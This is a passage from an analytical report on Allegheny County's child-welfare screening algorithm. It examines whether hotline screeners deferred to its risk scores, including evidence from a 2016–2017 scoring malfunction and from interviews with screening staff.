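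This is much better evidence that the default changed decisions more than the score did. It still doesn't separate the effect of the default from that of the warning, because the "high risk" notice also gives staff information. The low-risk notice also sets a default, but it had a smaller effect, with the rate falling only about three points more than it did for families with a low score and no default. Staff may be more willing to follow the tool's recommendation to open an investigation than its recommendation to close a referral.

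The two periods are more than three years apart, and other things changed between them. In July 2019 the county began fully investigating most new referrals about families with open cases, and from March 2020 the pandemic reduced the number of calls. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince adjusted for the pandemic and for open cases, but they warn that they cannot fully separate the tool's effects from those of other changes. Without adjustment, the rise for the high-risk group is even larger, from 51% to 82%. Other changes could explain the pattern only if they raised the rate sharply for families above the cut-off and left it almost unchanged for those just below. The pandemic seems unlikely to have done that. The change in handling open cases is a more plausible explanation, if those families were concentrated at the top of the scale and the adjustment did not fully account for them.

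### How often staff overrode the flag

Staff made many exceptions to the default. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff screened in 66% of cases where the tool showed a flag, so they overrode about a third of flags. The higher screen-in rates in the 2022 sample imply that staff overrode closer to a quarter. Under the later version, the unadjusted screen-in rate was 82%, which suggests that staff overrode the notice for just under a fifth of children.

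The 66% rate for cases that displayed the flag is also lower than the 71% that the 2020 paper reports for all cases that merited a flag, whether or not it appeared. If the flag had strongly influenced decisions in those first months, the cases that displayed it should have had the higher rate. The input error was not random, so the families whose flags did not appear may have given screeners other reasons to investigate.

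The scores did not make screeners' screen-in rates noticeably more alike. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince had expected them to, because every screener would get the same score for the same referral. In their 2019 evaluation, they looked at the 11 screeners who had handled at least 350 referrals both before and after the launch. After adjusting for the kinds of families each screener dealt with, they found no significant change in how much the rates varied. With only 11 screeners, however, they could have missed a modest change.

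## The scoring error of 2016 and 2017 as a test of deference

During the tool's first 17 months, screeners often saw miscalculated scores. The county's records about these families were still correct, and screeners could read them, so researchers could check whether decisions followed the faulty score or the family's actual history.

### How a family's history became a zero

When a screener ran the tool, it queried county databases and calculated its inputs on the spot. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that some of these queries wrongly returned zeros. The errors affected counts, such as the number of earlier referrals, and indicators, which are 1 if something is true of a person and 0 if it is not. At least some of the affected inputs described a family's past involvement with child welfare.

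A wrong zero gives no sign that anything is missing, because zero is the right value for many families. It also adds nothing to the model's weighted total, so if a query missed a child's recent stay in foster care, the model scored the child as if the stay had never happened.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services has described a programming fault that could explain the zeros. A call's data sit in temporary tables while staff screen it and move to permanent tables afterward. Programmers had written some inputs to search the permanent tables, which did not yet hold the call's data.

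Before the launch, the developers checked that the county's system and their own gave the same scores for past referrals. The data on those referrals were already complete, so the check could not have revealed a fault that appeared only during a live call. Tracing and correcting faults afterwards was slow. The tool calculated more than 800 inputs, although only 112 had any weight in the score. Each input had its own script, so staff had to correct every affected input separately. The system also saved too few intermediate steps to show easily where a value had gone wrong.

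Shown and assessed scores could also differ without a malfunction, because the people on a case change roles. Suppose a screener lists a mother's boyfriend as another adult in the home, and staff later identify him as the alleged perpetrator. The tool's first version considers whether the alleged perpetrator was ever on juvenile probation. If the boyfriend was, a later recalculation would give a different score, even though the original was correct given what the county knew during the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes usually affected the score less than the false zeros did.

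In its first four months, besides the problem with newborns' scores, the tool gave no score unless a child on the referral already had a county identification number, even if the parents had long records. The county fixed both problems by the end of November 2016, but the tool continued to give wrong scores.

### How common and how large the errors were

In the 2022 analysis, the score shown to screeners was too low in 5,836 of the referrals after the launch, too high in 2,652, and exactly right in the remaining 22%. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the shown score as usually equal or very close to the assessed score.

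The error probably lowered more scores than it raised, because most of the history that the queries lost would have raised a family's predicted risk. But some inputs lower the predicted risk, and a false zero in one of those would raise the score. Changes in people's roles could move the score in either direction.

A small error in the score could still remove the flag, since a removal score of 18 triggered it and a score of 17 did not. The flag was missing from 69% of the referrals that should have had one, but it wrongly appeared on only 41 of the other 8,097. A flag that appeared was therefore correct 96% of the time, but about a fifth of the referrals without a flag should have had one.

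### A referral that showed 12 instead of 18

Suppose the teacher's call about the hungry seven-year-old came in March 2017, and the child had no siblings. The county had received three other referrals about the child in the past year. A court had placed the child in foster care from October to December, and the county had since closed the case. The inputs to the tool's first version include the number of referrals about a child in the past year and whether the child was in placement in the past 180 days. With both inputs correct, the child's removal score would be 18, which is high enough for a flag.

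If the live queries return zero for both, the removal score drops to 12, and the re-referral score is even lower. The screener sees a 12 and no flag. Because the tool doesn't display its input values, the screener can't tell from the screen that the 12 leaves out the months in foster care.

The screener can still find this information elsewhere, and should have looked for it before running the tool. The county's case-management system, KIDS, holds the family's child-welfare history. A separate program, ClientView, displays records from the Data Warehouse, and court databases may show the case that led to the placement.

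It is less certain whether screeners actually checked the records. Hornby Zeller Associates, which evaluated the tool's introduction for the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, interviewed 12 screeners just before the launch. They said they checked KIDS for every referral and used court records consistently. Some searched ClientView for nearly every report, but others did so less than half the time.

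The screener in this example would therefore probably know about the foster care before seeing the 12. A false zero that hid a parent's mental-health treatment would be easier to miss, because that record is in ClientView. Screeners coped with this error, but they may not cope as well with errors in information they check less often.

### What blind deference would look like

Imagine a second family whose score is also 12, but correctly so. A screener who looked only at the score could not tell the two families apart. If all screeners worked that way, they would investigate families of both kinds equally often:

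P(screen in | shown 12, assessed 18) = P(screen in | shown 12, assessed 12)

The same would be true of every other score shown. If staff investigated the first kind of family more often, something besides the shown score must have influenced them.

De-Arteaga and colleagues made this comparison in their 2020 paper. They grouped referrals into bands by the score screeners saw and, within each band, compared screen-in rates for referrals whose scores were correct, too low or too high.

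Their 2022 paper reverses the comparison by looking at families with the same assessed score but different displayed scores. For example, two families might both be assessed at 18, with one shown as 18 and the other as 12. Screeners who rely on the score will be less likely to investigate the second family. The wrong number will make no difference if they rely entirely on the records and the call.

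The researchers built this comparison into the regression that they used to measure the effect of the tool's launch. The part of it that deals with errors, *E*, has four terms:

*E* = β₆*H* + β₇*L* + β₈*W* + β₉*N*

Each letter equals 1 if a referral has that error and 0 otherwise. All four are 0 for referrals made before the launch, when screeners saw no scores.

| Term | Error | Referrals | Coefficient if screeners follow the tool | Mistake this would suggest |
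|---|---|---|---|---|
| *H* | Shown score too high | 2,652 | Positive | Commission |
| *L* | Shown score too low | 5,836 | Negative | Omission |
| *W* | Flag wrongly present | 41 | Positive | Commission |
| *N* | Flag missing | 1,958 | Negative | Omission |

The researchers separated scores that were mistakenly high from those that were mistakenly low because screeners might be prone to one kind of mistake and not the other. They cite a similar study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) of sentencing recommendations that people had miscalculated in Maryland courts. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient but discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

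One referral can have two of the errors. The seven-year-old's referral has both a score that is too low and a missing flag, so the estimated effect of the error is β₇ + β₉. Of the referrals with a missing flag, 86% also had a score that was too low, so β₉ is not very informative on its own. Another 223 referrals had a missing flag but the correct score. This could happen when a child's re-referral score was the highest, because the displayed number then stayed correct while the removal score fell below 18.

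The terms also don't account for the size of an error, so a score one point too low counts the same as one 12 points too low. As a check, the researchers fitted a more flexible model in which the effect could vary with the gap between the two scores.

### Which families got wrong scores

Unlike in an ideal experiment, chance alone did not decide which families got a wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained two statistical models to predict the gap between shown and assessed scores from the other data on each referral, and both did substantially better than random guessing. This is unsurprising, since a false zero can only erase history that a family has, and families with long records had more history to erase.

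An invented set of screen-in rates shows why this matters:

| Assessed score | Shown score | Screened in |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 40% |
| 18 | 12 | 60% |
| 18 | 18 | 80% |

The difference between 40% and 60% rules out blind deference, because screeners saw a score of 12 for all these families. The families differed in other ways, but a screener who looked only at the score could not have responded to those differences.

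The difference between 60% and 80% looks like automation bias, because both groups have the same assessed score and staff investigated fewer of the families whose displayed score was 12. But the families with wrong scores may have been at lower risk, in ways that a screener could learn from the call but the model could not detect. In that case, 60% might be a sensible rate, and the lower score may not have misled anyone.

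For this reason, De-Arteaga and colleagues say that their data can show the absence of automation bias but that screening decisions alone cannot prove its presence. The first claim is slightly too strong. Unequal rates show that screeners did not follow the score blindly, but screeners may still have relied on it to some extent. In the invented example, staff could be using the records and still giving the score too much weight.

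Unequal rates also do not show that anyone noticed a mistake. Families with long histories may also face more serious allegations, so a screener who responded only to the allegation would investigate them more often whatever the score. The regression adjusts for the type of allegation but not for everything a caller says. The county's rule requiring a home visit to families with four or more uninvestigated referrals could have had a similar effect, although staff used that rule very rarely.

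To find out whether the groups differed in actual risk, the researchers fitted the same regression to outcomes after an investigation, such as whether the county accepted the family for service. That outcome is itself an imperfect measure of risk.

### An error nobody could reproduce

Neither the county nor the researchers managed to recreate the error, so they could not calculate the wrong score that each family would have received before the launch, when screeners saw no scores. Those scores would have let them compare how staff treated the affected families before and after the launch. If staff had already been investigating those families less often than others with the same assessed score, the wrong scores could not be the reason. Without that baseline, it is hard to separate the effect of seeing a wrong score from existing differences between the families.

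### The assessed score as a yardstick

The assessed score is the model's estimate with its inputs recalculated, and the model is often wrong about children even when its inputs are right. A screener who closes a referral assessed at 18 but shown as 12 has departed from what the model would have recommended, but the child may still have been safe.

Recalculation also adds some hindsight, because it uses roles and details that staff may have recorded after the call. The counts of high and low scores do not separate these cases from real malfunctions. Some faults may have affected both the original and the recalculated score. For example, recalculating would not correct for changes in how agencies recorded mental-health and addiction data, so the two scores could agree and both be wrong.

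Screeners may also have trusted this tool less than they would a more reliable one. When Hornby Zeller Associates surveyed 18 screeners in early 2017, 13 said they occasionally saw scores that seemed inaccurate given the family's history, and two said they saw such scores more often. If seeing such scores led to algorithm aversion, the test may understate how much screeners would defer to a tool that was nearly always right.

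### Why the researchers did not use a cut-off

A regression discontinuity design compares families just below a cut-off with families just above it. It suits tools that round a smoothly varying risk into bands. De-Arteaga and colleagues rejected it for the AFST because a single fact, such as a recent foster placement, can move a family across the boundary and might itself persuade a screener to investigate.

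The early problem with newborns' scores ruled out using the launch date as a different kind of cut-off, with referrals from July 2016 on one side and those from August 2016 on the other. The analysis includes only referrals with a usable score, so the mix of families in the data changed when the tool launched.

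## What screeners did when the score was wrong

Scores that were too low did little to reassure screeners. They investigated the affected families more often than other families with the same displayed score, and more often than families with the same assessed score and no error. Scores that were too high and flags that appeared by mistake may have influenced screeners more, but the evidence on mistaken flags comes from only 41 referrals.

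### Scores that were too low

In their 2020 paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues grouped referrals by the score screeners saw. When that score was 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60% of the referrals whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. If staff had relied on the score alone, the two rates would have been the same. The seven-year-old whose score dropped from 18 to 12 because a recent stay in foster care was missing would have been in the first group.

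There was a similar difference at the bottom of the scale, where staff screened in around 30% of the cases with the lowest shown scores but only a very small fraction of those with the lowest assessed scores. Many of the families they screened in despite a very low shown score must therefore have had a higher assessed score.

In another analysis, the researchers looked only at cases that merited a flag. The displayed score was correct for some of these families and far too low for others, but staff investigated about the same share at every level. Even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low, staff were as likely to investigate as when the flag appeared. Anchoring should have led them to investigate less often when the displayed score was lower.

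In 2022, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared families with the same assessed score. They estimated how much each kind of error changed the log-odds that a referral would be screened in. For investigated referrals, they also estimated how much it changed the log-odds that the county would accept the family for service or reopen a closed case.

| Error | Referrals | Screen-in (95% interval) | Service or reopened case (95% interval) |
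|---|---|---|---|
| Score too low | 5,836 | 0.530 (0.419 to 0.642) | 1.015 (0.850 to 1.181) |
| Score too high | 2,652 | 0.174 (0.071 to 0.277) | 0.203 (−0.033 to 0.439) |
| Flag missing | 1,958 | −0.220 (−0.364 to −0.077) | 0.125 (−0.084 to 0.334) |
| Flag wrongly present | 41 | 0.721 (−0.021 to 1.464) | −1.445 (−2.550 to −0.334) |

The first coefficient, 0.530, is positive, so screeners did not simply follow scores that were too low. It multiplies the odds of a screen-in by *e*^0.530, or 1.70, which would raise a 50% chance of investigation to 63%.

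The families with this error were probably in more danger than others with the same assessed score, since the false zeros mostly affected families with long histories. That is more likely than a falsely low score having made screeners more worried about a family. What investigators found supports this. The coefficient of 1.015 multiplies the odds of service or a reopened case by about 2.8. After the launch, 33% of investigated referrals had one of these outcomes, and multiplying the odds by 2.8 would raise a 33% chance to about 58%. Investigators didn't see the scores, so a wrong score could not have influenced them directly.

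The 2020 paper has a similar result for the score band from 11 to 15. Investigators accepted for service more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families in the band.

The estimate for scores that were too low changes little with the period or method. It is 0.554 using only referrals from after the launch, and 0.668 when comparing the three months before the launch with the three months after the fix for newborns' scores. In the more flexible model, the chance of a screen-in rose as the shown score fell further below the assessed score, up to a gap of five points, and then levelled off. If screeners had lowered their own judgement of risk toward the shown score, larger errors should have led to fewer investigations.

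Most families with a missing flag also had a score that was too low, so the researchers add the two coefficients for these families. The sum is 0.31, which means staff were more likely to investigate them than comparable families with a correct score and a visible flag.

Staff closed about 40% of the underestimated referrals in the 11-to-15 band without an investigation. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they did visit, so the closed referrals probably included some families who needed help. De-Arteaga and colleagues still conclude that screeners avoided errors of omission, which is fair if it means that the wrong scores did not noticeably add to such errors.

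### Scores that were too high

Screeners were less successful at discounting scores that were too high, if they discounted them at all. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, in most bands of the score shown, staff investigated families with an overestimated score about as often as families for whom the same score was correct. In the highest band, they investigated families with overestimated scores less often.

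Equal rates could mean that screeners follow the score. They could also occur if most of these scores were only a point or two too high, because the families would then barely differ in risk and screeners would have little to correct.

The 2022 regression shows a small effect in the direction of deference. Its coefficient of 0.174 would raise a 50% chance of investigation to about 54%. But investigators did not open fewer cases among families with inflated scores, as would be expected if those scores had led to unnecessary investigations. The coefficient for service is slightly positive, and a linear version of the model shows a significant rise of about five percentage points. These families may have been at higher risk than their assessed scores suggested, in which case the additional investigations were reasonable.

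De-Arteaga and colleagues found that wrong scores affected decisions mainly for families with low assessed scores and had almost no effect for the rest. A family assessed at 4 but shown as 9 was more likely to be investigated because of the error, while a family assessed at 14 but shown as 17 was not. The researchers say this might indicate some automation bias, because decisions followed the displayed score most closely at the low end of the scale.

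Allegheny's screeners did roughly the opposite of the judges in the Maryland sentencing study. They disregarded scores that would have justified doing nothing, and may have gone along with some that supported action. The reason may be that people in the two jobs fear different mistakes, though neither study tested this. A screener who wrongly closes a referral may later learn that the child died, whereas an unnecessary investigation rarely has consequences for the screener who ordered it.

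### Flags that appeared by mistake

De-Arteaga and colleagues interpret the results on mistaken flags differently in their two papers. In 2020, they reported that staff screened in 66% of all cases with a visible flag, but only 57% of those whose flag was a mistake. They took the lower rate as a sign that staff were correcting the tool's errors, and found this surprising because screening out a flagged referral needed a supervisor's approval.

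In 2022, researchers compared referrals that had a mistaken flag with similar referrals that had no flag, and found that staff investigated the flagged ones more often. For a referral with both a mistaken flag and a score that was too high, the coefficients add up to 0.895, which multiplies the odds of a screen-in by about 2.4. The researchers see this as a hint that the flag led screeners into errors of commission.

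Both interpretations can be right, because the 2020 paper compares these families with families at higher risk and the 2022 paper compares them with families at similar risk. The 2022 coefficients can be used to put all three groups side by side. Take three referrals with the same screener, month and type of allegation:

| Referral | Chance of a screen-in |
|---|---|
| Assessed score of 15, no flag merited or shown | 50% (assumed) |
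| Assessed score of 15, shown score too high, flag shown by mistake | 71% |
| Assessed score of 18, flag merited and shown | 76% |

The 2020 paper found that staff investigated wrongly flagged families less often than correctly flagged ones. The 2022 paper found that staff investigated wrongly flagged families much more often than they would have without the flag. Screeners may have resisted some mistaken flags and deferred to others.

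How much screeners deferred to the mistaken scores is very uncertain. The p-value for the combined coefficient is 0.02, so a result at least this large would occur about 2% of the time if these errors had no effect. That passes the usual threshold of 0.05 but not the 0.01 the researchers had set, so they do not count it as significant. A p-value of 0.02 implies a 95% interval of roughly 54% to 84% around the 71% in the table. The lower end would mean that the mistaken scores hardly affected screeners' decisions, and the upper end that screeners treated mistaken flags just like correct ones.

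The interpretation that screeners corrected for wrong scores is no more secure. The 57% rate comes from only 41 referrals, so its margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, and the true rate could easily be the same as the 66% for all visible flags. The 2020 paper counts children, but siblings share one decision, so counting them separately adds little information. Even the combined coefficient describes only 33 of the 41 referrals. The displayed score was correct in seven of the others and too low in one.

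Investigation outcomes favour the deference reading. The two coefficients for service sum to −1.242, which would lower a 33% chance of service or a reopened case to about 12%. Investigators therefore seem to have found less need among wrongly flagged families than among similar families without a flag, as one would expect if the flag had prompted investigations that staff would not otherwise have ordered. But only investigated families have an outcome, so this estimate is based on even fewer cases.

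Seeing the flag may also have made a small difference for the much larger group of families who merited one. Added to the coefficient for low scores, the missing-flag coefficient describes how staff treated those families overall. On its own, it compares families whose flag was missing with families whose flag appeared, given the same assessed score and the same kind of error in the number. It is −0.220, which would lower a 77% chance of investigation to about 73%. The unadjusted rates show no such difference, so this finding depends on the regression having adjusted correctly for how the two groups differed.

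A screener could follow a mistaken flag without believing it. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to override a flag, and on a busy day they may have found it easier to let the investigation go ahead. In that case, the approval rule would have caused the error, and a score of 19 without a flag might not have had the same effect.

### Correcting the score or not using it

Screeners' decisions matched the correct scores better than the incorrect scores they were shown. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says this shows that staff treat the tool as a helpful source of information without relying on it too much. But screeners who ignored the score would have produced the same match.

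Suppose two screeners handle identical calls about the seven-year-old. The first sees the score of 12, remembers reading that a court placed the child in foster care last autumn, decides that the score must be wrong, and recommends an investigation. The second runs the tool because the rules require it, ignores the score, and recommends an investigation because of the foster care. Only the first has caught an error, but the county's data would show the same assessed score, shown score and decision for both.

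The table below sets out what each kind of behaviour would produce if the families were otherwise alike.

| Comparison | If staff followed the tool | If staff never used it | If staff used it but noticed errors | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown score of 11 to 15, too low or not | Equal rates | Higher rate where too low | Higher rate where too low | Almost 60% against about 30% |
| Flag merited, shown score high or low | Lower rate where shown score is low | Equal rates | Equal rates | About equal |
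| Same assessed score, shown score too high or correct | Higher rate where too high | Equal rates | Equal rates | Slightly higher where too high |
| No flag merited, flag shown by mistake or not | Higher rate with the flag | Equal rates | Equal rates | Higher with the flag, in 41 referrals |
| Before and after the launch | Decisions change | No change | Decisions change | Decisions changed |

The results on low scores and on families who merited a flag are good evidence that screeners did not blindly defer to the tool. They don't show whether screeners noticed the errors or never used the tool, because the decisions would have been the same either way. The results on high scores and mistaken flags suggest that the tool had some influence even when it was wrong, but these results are weak or rest on few cases.

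The change at the launch is the only evidence that distinguishes the two possibilities. Given that change, it is unlikely that screeners as a group ignored the tool. But if the launch mainly led them to read the records more carefully, many of them may still have ignored the score on any given call.

Screeners' descriptions of their own habits support both explanations. In Hornby Zeller Associates' early 2017 survey, 39% said they always or almost always used the tool to inform their recommendations, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. Another third used it occasionally, and more than a quarter did not report using it even occasionally. If those answers were accurate, a large share of the apparent corrections must have come from screeners who gave the score little attention.

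The survey also asked whether screeners searched the records again after seeing a high score. More than 60% said they rarely or never did, mostly because they had already done their searches or saw no point in another when the score was based on the same data. The second reason was a poor one at the time because the tool often miscounted those data. A screener who relied on it would have had no reason to check whether a surprising score was wrong.

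Most of the screeners surveyed had noticed scores that seemed inaccurate. They said they responded by telling a supervisor, going through the available data themselves or contacting technology staff. At least some screeners were therefore comparing the score with what they knew about the family. It is not known how often they did so, or whether the scores they doubted were the ones affected by the fault.

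The county's screen-in rates by type of score are just as hard to interpret. From December 2016 to November 2018, staff screened in 31% of referrals in the low category, 42% in the medium category, 47% in the high category and 61% of those with a mandatory flag. The rise from low to high is modest for a tool meant to guide these decisions. It could mean that screeners often ignored the score, or that they used it but adjusted for its errors. Chouldechova and colleagues (2018), whose study the county's research review summarises, found that decisions matched screeners' own ratings of risk and safety more closely than they matched the score, which is also consistent with both explanations.

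Screeners were supposed to review the case before running the tool, so many could have reached the right decision without noticing that the score was wrong. A screener who has already decided to recommend an investigation can see a score of 12 and move on without asking whether it is correct.

Screeners can also look at a score without acting on it. *Better Together?* (2025), a trial of a similar tool in Colorado, found that teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it, although nobody required them to consult it. Allegheny's screeners had to run the tool, so a score appearing on their screen is even weaker evidence that they used it.

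It is hard to establish from these data whether screeners trusted the score when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. When the score was right, a screener who relied on it would usually have made the same decision as one who relied on the records, so the decisions don't show how much screeners trusted correct scores. If screeners relied little on wrong scores, they may have relied little on all scores.

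In 2020, De-Arteaga and colleagues wrote that screeners were "seemingly able to identify" underestimated risk. But they also suggested that screeners might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the values behind each score, which implies that screeners had not detected it. A screener could know that a family was in more danger than the score indicated without realising that the software was malfunctioning. The evidence supports the claim that screeners often recognised families at high risk, but it does not show that they recognised the tool was broken.

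Why a screener disregarded the score makes no difference to the family, because an investigator visits either way, but it matters to any county that wants staff to follow its tool more closely. If screeners avoided these errors by using the score selectively, greater trust in a better tool might do no harm. But if they avoided them because they were hardly using the score, persuading them to rely on it would remove the protection against wrong scores.

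### What made correction possible

De-Arteaga and colleagues discussed their results with county staff and suggested several features of the hotline that could explain them. These explanations are hypotheses, because none of the features varied in a way that the researchers could test.

First, screeners could still see the original records, which the false zeros had not changed. An error in the databases would have distorted the score and misled the screener too. For example, if a clerk had entered the child's foster care placement under a duplicate identity, the score would have been too low, and the file the screener opened might not have mentioned the placement.

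Screeners also had the current allegation, which the tool's first version left out. They had long relied heavily on it, according to the developers' report for the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. A caller's description of a child left alone overnight was just as alarming when the score was wrong. Later versions do include the allegation, so a fault in them could affect how the tool treats information that screeners have used as an independent guide, though screeners would still have heard the call themselves.

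De-Arteaga and colleagues think it may also have mattered that screeners had time to inspect the records. The period they studied includes the staff shortage of late 2017, when screeners had less time to check. If time was essential, screeners should have deferred to wrong scores more often in those months. Nobody has published a comparison of those months with the rest of the period, and the habit of sorting calls before running the tool would complicate one, since rushed screeners were also relying on the score less.

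Many of the screeners had learned the job before the tool existed, and were used to making decisions from the call and their own interpretation of a family's records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the launch would do as well, and *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) examines whether more experienced staff were better at compensating for the same fault. If the skill depends on having worked without a score, it will become rarer as those screeners leave, unless the county teaches it.

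Supervisors may also deserve some of the credit. They could see the screener's notes, the caller's account and the score, and the data include only the supervisors' final decision. A case that looks like a screener's correction could therefore be one where the screener accepted a low score and the supervisor did not.

Finally, the tool gave no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this could have made mistakes either harder or easier to catch. If the screen had listed the inputs behind the seven-year-old's score of 12, including a zero for recent placements, a screener who remembered the foster care would have spotted the mistake at once and could have reported it. But a screener who had not yet opened the child's file might have accepted the zero without checking.

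## How screeners interpret and argue with the score

Hotline records can't show whether a screener who went against a score had found a mistake in it or ignored it. To learn how staff reason, researchers, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, sat beside them at work in July 2021. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes about 37.5 hours of observation and interviews with nine call screeners and four supervisors. Staff thought aloud while making decisions, and the interviews averaged 47 minutes.

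The researchers heard about far more decisions than they saw. They watched screeners take 32 calls, only seven of which led to a recommendation with the tool, and watched two supervisors make another 14 decisions. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) draws on the same visits, so agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation.

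By 2021 the county had fixed the scoring error and replaced the tool's first version. The interviews therefore show how staff treat a score they disagree with, and only indirectly how they treated the incorrect scores of 2016 and 2017.

### What screeners learn from the call and the records

Screeners try to work out why a family's record looks the way it does. Repeated referrals tend to raise the score whatever their cause, but a screener who has spoken to the people involved may conclude that the referrals come from two separated parents reporting each other. Kawakami and colleagues saw a few screeners explain high scores this way. Another screener set aside a parent's criminal history because the parent had stayed out of trouble for ten years and seemed to have started a new life.

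Sometimes staff think the score reflects the wrong people. One screener described a high score that seemed to come mainly from a child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff overrode the score. In another case, the score was low but the caller made worrying allegations about a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no information about the visit, and staff screened the referral in.

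Cheng and colleagues watched screeners reason through several referrals of this kind:

- A friend reported a single mother of four for using drugs and neglecting the children, some of whom had serious dental problems. One child had been truant a month earlier. The score was 11, which the screener considered low, but the screener recommended an investigation because of the combination. One or two of the concerns alone would not have been enough.
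- A caller said that a mother was withholding her daughter's prescribed mental-health medicine. The tool showed the low-risk notice. The screener decided to go against it because the allegation was serious and an earlier report had made the same complaint.
- A judge told the county to look into the family of a child in juvenile custody. The family had many earlier referrals and had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times. The screener correctly predicted a high score, which turned out to be 20, but wanted to screen the referral out because the child was already locked up.

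In the last case, the screener argued that an investigation would achieve nothing, not that the prediction was wrong. The score of 20 may have been a fair estimate of the family's long-term prospects. The screener's reasoning holds only if no other child in the home was at risk.

Staff also think about who is calling and why. Five screeners told Cheng and colleagues that they considered a family's race to allow for prejudice in the reports. One gave the example of a caller shocked to hear a Black parent swear at an unharmed child. Others said they ignored race. The researchers use these accounts to explain why staff decisions were less racially unequal than the tool's recommendations.

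Kawakami and colleagues say their observations validate a suggestion by De-Arteaga and colleagues that screeners made up for wrong scores by checking them against information the model lacked. The observations support half of this, since staff clearly have such information and use it. But as far as anyone knew, most of the scores staff rejected in 2021 were not miscalculated, and staff objected to what the model counted. Only the case of the jailed father resembles an error in the inputs. Staff can also misread context, for instance by dismissing a true report as another move in a custody dispute. Cheng and colleagues say it is unclear how reliably staff can tell when a score is too high or too low.

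### What screeners think the score contains

Most staff knew very little about how the tool worked, even after using it for up to five years. They remembered brief training on how to run it and view the score, but few recalled being told which records it used or how much each one counted, and one screener asked the interviewer about this.

The county publishes long technical documents about the model online, but it deliberately told its own staff little about it. The tool's designers and administrators worried that screeners who knew the inputs might enter data in ways that produced the score they wanted.

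Staff worked out their own theories instead. Kawakami and colleagues compared these with the published model:

| What staff believed | What the model does |
|---|---|
| More earlier referrals raise the score | Gives past referrals a positive weight |
| More contact with public services raises it | Gives substance-abuse records a small positive weight and records of neurotic disorders a small negative one; has not used welfare records since November 2018 |
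| More people on the referral raise it | Gives positive weights to the numbers of parents, victims and alleged perpetrators, but a negative one to the number of children |
| Younger alleged victims raise it | Gives infants, toddlers and preschoolers more weight than teenagers |
| The current allegation has little or no effect (some staff) | Has included the broad type of allegation since 2018 |

Staff were mostly right about which facts affected the score, but less reliable about whether each fact raised or lowered it, and by how much. They may have been more accurate about family size than the model's weights suggest, because an additional child slightly lowers the estimate for each child but also adds another chance of a high score, and staff see only the household's highest score.

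These theories affect decisions because a screener who thinks they know why a score is high can decide whether the reason is a good one. One supervisor said it was easy to recognise a wrong score when the only complaint was that a 15- or 16-year-old was missing school. The supervisor thought the score was high because of the teenager's contact with various public programmes, which had no bearing on school attendance. A screener said that a niece with three children by three fathers was a good mother but would surely get a high score if anyone reported her.

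Staff who misunderstand how the model works can discount a score for a reason that doesn't apply. Someone who believes the model leaves out the allegation is especially likely to count it twice, because the score already includes it. One staff member knew that allegation types affected the score and avoided recording too many if they might raise it unfairly. This is a mild form of the behaviour the county had hoped to prevent by withholding information.

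### Guessing the score and learning from surprises

Screeners made a game of predicting the score. They would research a family, announce their guess, and then run the tool. They also discussed puzzling scores across their cubicles, although the official procedure assigns one screener and one supervisor to each referral. A supervisor described colleagues asking one another why a referral had scored 19 when nothing in the allegations seemed to justify it.

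Some screeners tested how much a family member's records changed the score by running the tool without that person, then adding the person back and running it again. This method is limited because the tool uses the saved referral, so screeners cannot change much without making the record inaccurate.

Guessing the score before seeing it could help screeners catch errors. If the seven-year-old's screener expects about 18 because of the recent foster care and gets 12, the gap is a reason to look again. What the screener does next depends on whether they can explain the gap. One screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score, then corrected that belief after adding allegations of neglect and a caregiver's substance abuse to an old truancy referral and watching the score rise. A supervisor who ran the tool several times saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent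 change in the data, and learned only that the tool seemed unreliable.

Screeners can't easily tell a software fault from a model using some record they hadn't thought of. It is therefore less likely that screeners in 2016 and 2017 recognised false zeros as software faults, even when they thought a score was too low.

Experiences like these made some staff distrust the tool. One said that relying on it without knowing what data went into it was like religious faith. Several said they would use the score better if they knew, for example, which three facts had affected it most, or could remove a fact and see how the score changed. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022), which describes later work with staff on training materials, says they had difficulty judging when to rely on the tool partly because they lacked instruction.

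### Safety now and removal within two years

Some disagreements would remain even if staff understood the model perfectly, because they and the model are estimating different things. The score estimates the chance that a court will remove a child within two years. Staff distinguish between safety (whether a child is in danger now) and risk (whether harm may come later). One screener said that a dirty home is a risk but not an impending danger. Screeners ask callers whether there is food in the fridge, whether the children have sheets on their beds and whether the parents drink or use drugs.

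For the hungry seven-year-old, the score and the allegation can support different decisions. If there is no food at home tonight, the child needs help even if the family has no history and scores 3. If the child only missed breakfast, a score of 19 would still indicate poor long-run prospects for the family, but there would be little in the call to investigate.

Staff objected to removal as the outcome to predict for several reasons. Two screeners told Cheng and colleagues that children often enter foster care for reasons other than abuse or neglect, such as refusing to go home after a conflict with a parent. The researchers did not check this claim. Others pointed out that many children who need protection never enter care. One screener observed that the county's involvement raises the chance of removal, since only the county can remove a child. The same screener doubted that the tool found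 families the county would otherwise miss, because the county had already investigated many high-scoring families repeatedly.

The county sees the difference in aims as the point of the tool. Erin Dalton, now the department's director, told Hurley that screeners wanted to focus on the immediate allegation rather than the child's risk a year or two later. "They call it clinical decision-making," Dalton said. "I call it someone's opinion."

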